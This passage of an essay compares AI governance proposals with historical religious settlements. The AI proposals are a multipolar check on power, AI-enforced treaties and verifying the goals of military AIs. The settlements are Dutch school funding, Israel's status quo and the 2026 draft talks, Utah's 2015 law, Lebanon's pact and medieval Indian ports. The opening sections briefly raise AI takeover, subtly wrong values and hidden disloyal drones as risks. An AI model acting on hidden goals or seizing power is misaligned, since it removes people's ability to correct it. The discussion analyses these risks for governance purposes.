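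Trivedi and colleagues reject a single well-aligned system as the solution because it would still have to deal with people and institutions that adapt to it, and if its values were subtly wrong, nothing would be left to correct it. Leibo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, think the main danger is any person, machine or close coalition gaining overwhelming power. They would prevent this with many centres of authority that monitor and punish one another, rather than rely on removing the desire for power from every AI.

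The two sides disagree less than they seem to. plex didn't want one Mind to rule the Culture, and admired a society in which the other Minds would unite to stop any Mind that did something repulsive. Weingast describes the same kind of joint resistance among citizens. Leibo and colleagues' approach needs something similar, because having many centres of authority doesn't protect anyone if they can't act together.

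Human resistance may also become less effective. *Liberty by Design* argues that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and that governments and armies fail when enough people walk out. A commander with a fully automated army wouldn't need anyone's consent. Even if citizens agreed perfectly about when to resist, their refusal would weaken the commander much less.

### Contracts that machines enforce

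AI might instead solve the commitment problem. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also from Forethought, describes how they might work. Two countries would write a treaty and train an AI to understand and enforce it. They would store copies of the AI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the original's goals. Every military and police AI in both countries would also have to obey the treaty.

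Under such a treaty, the police robots would refuse to help the town's religious majority close the road all day, however strong the majority became, so it would no longer be tempted to try. But each side would have to verify the goals of every armed machine the other owned, because one hidden squadron of disloyal drones could defeat the scheme. Forethought thinks future methods for reading an AI's internal workings could make this verification possible in principle.

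The countries would also have to trust each other until the enforcer was ready. A side with a one-in-five chance of winning an AI race might trade that chance for a guaranteed fifth of the benefits. But if it then won, it would have no selfish reason to hand over the other four fifths. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warns that many such deals would not be enforceable by default, partly because courts often won't enforce contracts over future income. It suggests private arbitration, enforcement by AI, and better diplomatic arrangements for treaties between major powers.

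Enforcement can also be too effective. Forethought worries that one dominant power could use the same methods to lock in its constitution indefinitely. Even a fair agreement could bind both communities to the town's prayer timetable after they had come to hate it. Forethought notes that treaties need not last for ever. An expiry date would help, but whoever held power when the treaty expired would have an advantage in writing the next one.

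### Which premises matter most

Whether plex is right depends heavily on how quickly one actor could pull ahead. If the lead grows over decades, rivals can renegotiate, form coalitions and build defences. If it grows within months, they may have to choose, like the secular residents, between acting now and accepting whatever terms come later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

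Secrecy matters almost as much. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains a result by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If rivals could see a state investing in military power that would take time to arrive, they could threaten it early enough to deter the investment, and the dangerous shift in power would never happen. Reliable inspection of AI projects would therefore greatly help Tang's approach. Inspection would help less in the town, where everyone can already see the religious population growing but nobody may forbid people to have children.

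It also matters whether the strongest actor still needs anyone else. A company that depends on foreign chips, customers and staff has a lot to lose from conflict. So does a religious majority that depends on secular doctors and taxpayers. Automation could reduce that dependence. Tang thought that enough major players following common rules could restrain the rest, while plex feared that a single large defector might defeat them. Who is right depends on how much the others could still withhold from that defector.

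plex's authority at the top would need most of the same conditions. It would have to exist before anyone gained a decisive lead, and it would have to detect defectors early enough to stop them. Rival powers would also have to agree to create it while each still hoped to win, and to trust that nobody would capture it afterwards.

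## What settlements across religious divides have achieved

By 1917, the Dutch religious and liberal parties had agreed to change the constitution, but two successive parliaments had to pass the changes, the second by a two-thirds majority. Each side had to trust the other not to use the election in between to win seats and then demand better terms. The main parties therefore agreed not to run candidates against each other's sitting members. All hundred members of the lower house kept their seats, fifty of them unopposed and the rest against outsiders.

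### Dutch schools and votes

Dutch Protestants and Catholics had spent decades asking the state to pay for schools that taught their faith. By 1917 these schools received some subsidy, but their supporters wanted equal funding. Many liberals thought public money should go to public schools open to every denomination. Liberals and socialists wanted every man to have the vote. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Hundred years of universal suffrage, a celebration*, only 15.6 per cent of Dutch people could vote in 1913. Each camp held about half the seats in parliament, so neither could change the constitution alone.

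In 1913, a liberal government set up one committee on voting and another on schools, each with members from across parliament. The committees soon agreed to treat the two questions as one deal, which Jerusalem's traffic authority refused to do with its two streets. The religious parties got a constitutional right to equal funding and accepted votes for all men, although the main Protestant party had preferred to give the vote to heads of households. The liberals gave up the public schools' privileged claim on the budget. Only two members of the lower house voted against the schools amendment.

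The liberals then did very badly under the rules they had asked for. In 1918 their three parties fell from 39 of the 100 seats to 15, while the three main religious parties rose from 45 to 50 and formed the next government. The liberals kept their side of the bargain anyway. Proportional representation, which was part of the deal, meant no party could govern alone, and religious parties sat in every government until 1994.

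More than half of Dutch adults now have no religion, but the constitution still guarantees independent schools the same public funding as public schools. About two thirds of pupils attend these independent schools, many of which have a religious character. Dutch judges may not strike down an act of parliament for breaching the constitution, so parliament itself has had to uphold the guarantee. Many secular parents like these schools, which has probably helped to preserve the funding.

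The settlement disadvantaged women, who had no say in it. They could stand for parliament from 1917, but the men who made the deal left women's right to vote to a later parliament, which granted it in 1919. The settlement also encouraged Protestants, Catholics and socialists to live separately, with their own newspapers, unions and youth clubs. Lijphart admired this system's stability, but it could confine a child who didn't share her parents' beliefs. More recently, Muslims have opened schools under the same constitutional article, and the Party for Freedom has campaigned to close them while leaving Christian schools alone.

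### Israel's status quo

The Jewish Agency, which led the Jewish community in Palestine before Israel existed, made a much looser bargain in 1947. A United Nations committee was visiting to consider the country's future, and the Agency's chairman, David Ben-Gurion, did not want religious Jews to testify against a Jewish state. In June he and two colleagues wrote to Agudat Yisrael, an ultra-Orthodox movement that had opposed Zionism. They promised that Saturday would be the legal day of rest, that state kitchens would serve kosher food, and that religious schools would keep their autonomy if they taught a minimum of general subjects. They also promised to do what they could on marriage to avoid splitting the Jewish people, but said the state would not be a theocracy.

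In return, the Jewish Agency got a more united front, and Agudat Yisrael later joined Israel's first governments. No court could enforce the letter, but its promises survived because prime ministers kept needing religious parties' votes. People came to call the arrangement the status quo. The letter's vagueness helped both sides agree to it but left them to argue about what it meant, as Jerusalem's committee found in 1996.

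Many of the people the deal disadvantages had no part in making it. Israel has no civil marriage, so hundreds of thousands of immigrants from the former Soviet Union whom the rabbinate doesn't recognise as Jewish cannot marry a Jewish partner there. Couples fly to Cyprus to marry instead, and the state registers the marriage when they return. Going abroad doesn't help a Jewish woman whose husband refuses her a religious divorce.

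The letter did not mention the army, but in 1948 Ben-Gurion separately allowed about 400 students at yeshivas, where men study religious texts, to put off military service. Menachem Begin's government removed the limit after the 1977 election. By 2024 there were about 63,000 yeshiva students of draft age, more than 150 times the original number, while Israel's population had grown about twelvefold. According to Associated Press' *Eisenkot's coalition talks hinge on 2 ultra-Orthodox rabbis* (2026), less than 10 per cent of Haredi men now serve, which angers families whose sons and daughters have fought in the recent wars. The exemption has also required Haredi men to stay in full-time study, when some might have preferred a job.

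The Supreme Court rejected one legal basis for the exemption after another. In June 2024 it ruled that the state had to draft yeshiva students because no exemption law was in force. Parliament passed a law in July 2026 to stop the arrest of Haredi draft evaders. The court suspended it within a day, according to Bandel and Freid's *High Court freezes law shielding ultra-Orthodox draft dodgers from arrest* (2026). In September a nine-judge panel unanimously struck it down, according to Baruch's *Supreme Court unanimously strikes down law freezing arrests of haredi draft evaders* (2026).

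### The bargain of December 2026

Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, campaigned in Israel's October election on conscripting the ultra-Orthodox. He and his allies won 48 of the 120 seats and then needed the support of United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party with seven. Two rabbis in their nineties had to approve any agreement, and by 3 December they had rejected two drafts. On 6 December Eisenkot said he had formed a government, which parliament still had to approve, according to the Associated Press's *Israeli opposition leader forms government in bid to oust Netanyahu* (2026).

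The two sides remained far apart that day. Baruch (2026) reported in *As mandate nears expiry, Eisenkot weighs seeking more time to form government* that the rabbis wanted to exempt everyone registered at a yeshiva, with no sanctions and no checks on attendance. Eisenkot wanted biometric attendance checks and wanted the rabbis to tell young men who weren't studying to enlist. A draft that Baruch and Brandwein (2026) described in *Eisenkot backs down against haredi demands* would exempt Torah students through a Basic Law and aim to enlist half of each Haredi age group within several years. Eisenkot's own legal adviser called the arrangement "completely untenable".

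This is a commitment problem in both directions. The Haredi parties wanted guarantees that the promises would survive the swearing-in, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot pushes to bring UTJ into government*. The proposed timetable, which i24NEWS's *Eisenkot’s Yashar pledges Basic Law on yeshiva draft exemptions within 90 days* (2026) describes, goes some way to meet them:

| Stage | What would happen |
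|---|---|
| **Within 90 days** | Parliament passes the Basic Law, before it votes on the budget |
| **Within six months** | Parliament holds a first vote on a separate conscription law, which nobody has yet written |
| **After the conscription law passes** | The Basic Law takes effect |
| **If the coalition misses its deadlines** | United Torah Judaism may vote against the coalition |
| **If the coalition won't back the conscription law** | Eisenkot votes to dissolve parliament |
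| **If too few Haredim enlist** | A committee reviews the law, which could lead to its repeal |

United Torah Judaism would probably have to support the budget before its exemption took effect. Eisenkot's side would depend on rabbis encouraging enlistment, which no timetable can guarantee. i24NEWS points out that even rabbis who support the framework have not publicly urged men outside full-time study to enlist. Shas, another Haredi party, took no part in the talks, and its opposition could lead the rabbis to take a harder line.

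A Basic Law is also weaker than the Dutch amendment. Basic Laws serve as Israel's constitution, but parliament can pass or change most of them by an ordinary majority. In January 2024 the Supreme Court struck down an amendment to one for the first time. Rabbi Dov Lando still thinks a Basic Law is the exemption's only chance of surviving judicial review. He may be right, but a later government could repeal the law without any Haredi party's consent.

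### Utah's law of 2015

Gay-rights campaigners in Utah had spent years asking for a state law against discrimination in jobs and housing. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which most of the state's legislators belonged, worried that such laws would be used against its schools and members. In October 2014, federal court rulings made same-sex marriage legal in Utah. The Church could no longer prevent these marriages, and employers could still legally fire people for them, so both sides now had something to gain from the legislature.

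Church leaders announced in January 2015 that they would support protection for gay and transgender people if it came with protection for religion. About six weeks later the governor signed the law, which banned discrimination in employment and housing based on sexual orientation or gender identity. The law exempted religious organisations, their affiliates, the Boy Scouts and employers with fewer than 15 workers. It also gave employees some protection for expressing religious or moral views about marriage and sexuality, as long as they didn't harass anyone or disrupt work.

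A companion law required every county clerk's office to make someone available to marry any eligible couple, so a clerk with religious objections could leave the ceremony to someone else. This arrangement would have been much harder to copy in a town with one bakery, and the legislators left shops out altogether. A Utah baker could still refuse a same-sex couple, as before the law.

Many religious Utahns had come to think it unfair to fire or evict someone for being gay, and they could act on that belief without giving up their view of marriage. The two sides clearly still disagreed about marriage itself. In November 2015 the Church classed members in same-sex marriages as apostates and barred their children from baptism until they were 18, a policy it reversed in 2019.

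Utah's 2015 law was still in force ten years later, and the state's Labor Commission handles job discrimination complaints. The law mattered less to gay and transgender workers after 2020, when the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law already protected them from discrimination at work. Utah's legislature has since restricted transgender girls' participation in school sports, medical treatment for transgender minors, and transgender people's use of some facilities in public buildings. None of these measures repealed the 2015 bargain, but they show how little it protected people on issues it didn't address. Transgender teenagers took no part in the original talks, and neither did most people who work for small or religious employers.

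Utah may have been an unusually easy place to bargain, because one church could speak for most religious residents. Supporters took a similar proposal to Congress in 2019, but religious conservatives and gay-rights organisations both objected, and it did not pass.

### Lebanon's quotas

Lebanon's Christian and Muslim leaders divided control of the state in an unwritten National Pact in 1943, as the country was gaining independence from France. Christians agreed not to seek French protection, and Muslims agreed not to seek union with a larger Arab state. The president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and, by later custom, the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians got six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio that reflected the 1932 census.

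The pact let rival communities win independence together and govern for three decades, apart from a short conflict in 1958. But the Muslim population grew faster, and Christian leaders had no reason to want a new census, which Lebanon hasn't held since 1932. The fixed shares were among the grievances behind the civil war that began in 1975, along with the presence of armed Palestinian groups and interference by Syria and Israel. The war killed more than 100,000 people.

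The Taif Agreement of 1989 helped end Lebanon's civil war by giving Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament and moving power from the president to the cabinet. Syria, which had troops in Lebanon until 2005, acted as guarantor and used the position to control Lebanese politics. Most militias disarmed, but Hezbollah kept its weapons.

Leaders at Taif also promised to phase out sectarian politics. This has not happened, and the politicians who would have to do it owe their seats to the quotas. Lebanon had no president from October 2022 to January 2025 because parliament could not agree on one. Religious courts still control marriage and divorce, so Lebanese couples who want a civil wedding fly to Cyprus, as Israeli couples do. In 2019 huge crowds from many sects demanded an end to the whole system. The quotas reserve nothing for people who want to take part in politics as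 citizens rather than as members of a sect.

The Taif Agreement ended a terrible civil war in Lebanon. A settlement can be worth having for that reason alone, even if it leaves the next generation with a poor way of governing itself.

### Traders in medieval ports

The politicians in all four countries had to bargain over a state that their communities already shared. Hindus and Muslims in South Asia's medieval ports had reason to get along because each group could earn more with the other nearby. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, tested whether this incentive had a lasting effect on their towns.

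Jha identified 59 towns that had traded directly overseas before the eighteenth century and compared them with other towns in undivided India. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10 per cent of the former ports had a Hindu-Muslim riot, against roughly 40 per cent of the others. After adjusting for geography and medieval history, he estimated that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, which researchers usually associate with more violence.

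The explanation begins with the pilgrimage to Mecca, which was also an enormous textile market where only Muslim merchants could sell. A Hindu mob that stole a merchant's cloth could not take over his access to Mecca, and if he left, the town would lose its buyer. Hindus supplied goods and local services in return. Because any Muslim could join the pilgrimage and start trading, merchants had to compete, which passed some of the profit on to the Hindus who supplied them. Jha contrasts this with closed trading minorities, such as the ethnic Chinese in Indonesia, whose visible wealth has made them targets.

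These incentives could be strong enough to overcome terrible memories. The Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath in 1026 and killed many of its people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he could settle in the neighboring port.

Trade alone doesn't account for the peace. Towns on inland routes, where Hindus could build their own trading networks, had no fewer riots and by some estimates more. The same was true of towns with Mughal mints, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen probably competed for the same patrons. Ahmadabad, once a city of this kind, is less than 140 miles from the old port of Surat and has a similar share of Muslims. But in the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of violence and more than 324 deaths, while Surat was largely calm.

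By the eighteenth century Europeans had ended Muslim merchants' dominance of the ocean trade, so something else must have kept the peace afterwards. Jha points to local institutions such as joint businesses, charities that served both religions, and trades in which each group specialised. In Surat the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, still follow a religious leader who can tell a member which business to enter. They have also paid for clinics that treat non-Muslims.

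Traders might have picked towns that were already peaceful. To test this, Jha used inlets in the medieval coastline, which made a town more likely to become a port but probably had nothing to do with its people's tolerance. The results pointed the same way as the main comparison, but only two of the twelve estimates were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Better evidence comes from 13 ports that had silted up by 1901, which had a similar reduction in riots even though ships could no longer reach them. Ports that were active under colonial rule had no such reduction, so the effect doesn't seem to come from living by the sea.

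The tolerance also had limits. Most of the medieval ports had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995, and their advantage shrank after 1950, though they were still about half as prone to riots as similar towns. The good name the Bohras had earned didn't extend to other Muslims. One Bohra told Jha that neighbours in a mostly non-Muslim part of Surat refused to rent to him when he said he was a Muslim, then welcomed him when he added that he was a Bohra.

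### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did values converge first? | What happened to sacred issues? | Did it survive a shift in numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | No | The parties traded school funding for votes and let each school teach its own beliefs | Yes, in both directions |
| **Israel** | No | Religious parties gave political support in return for rules on the Sabbath and marriage | Much of it did, but the draft exemption is in crisis |
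| **Utah** | Partly, on jobs and housing | The law set aside the morality of same-sex relationships | Not yet tested |
| **Lebanon** | No | Each sect kept its own family law | No, leaders had to rewrite it after a war |
| **Medieval ports** | No sign of it | Each religion kept its own practices | Partly, as the advantage shrank after Partition |

These groups did not need to agree about God, or even about justice, before cooperating. Utah comes closest to an exception, but its two sides still disagreed about much of what they settled. Some views did change later. The Dutch became far more secular, for example, but that happened decades after their bargain, which had not required it.

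Nobody in these cases sold a sacred value for money alone, which fits the experiments in which offers of cash angered absolutists. Dutch Protestants got religious schools and their opponents got votes in exchange, so each side could tell its followers that it had won something it believed in. Material benefits also played a part. United Torah Judaism's interim terms included two ministries as well as a freeze on arrests, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot, UTJ make progress in coalition talks despite deadlock over conscription law* (2026). But the party wanted the ministries in addition to the exemption and showed no sign of accepting them as a substitute.

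How well a settlement works as the groups' sizes change seems to depend heavily on how its terms are written. Dutch school funding follows the pupils, so if a thousand children move from public to religious schools, other taxpayers pay about the same as before. Lebanon fixed its allocation of seats, which became less representative as the population changed. Israel's exemption from military service puts a heavier burden on everyone else as the exempt group grows. Suppose the army needs 6,000 days of reserve duty from 100 men. If 5 are exempt, each of the others serves about 63 days, and if 25 are exempt, each serves 80. Israel capped exemptions until 1977, and keeping a cap would have limited that burden.

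That explanation is plausible, but four settlements can't establish it. The Netherlands was also richer than Lebanon and had no foreign army enforcing its constitution, and either difference might matter more than the funding formula. These settlements are also well known because they ended in a deal. Negotiations that collapsed early rarely become known, so famous cases make bargaining look easier than it is. Jha's study is stronger in this respect because it includes towns that had riots as well as those that didn't, but it covers one region and one kind of trade.

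A fairer test would include every country that was fighting over religious schools around 1900, regardless of the outcome. One was France, where secular republicans won outright, without a bargain. They banned religious orders from teaching in 1904 and separated church and state a year later. There were riots over church inventories in 1906 but no civil war, and in 1959 the state began paying the teachers in most Catholic schools anyway.
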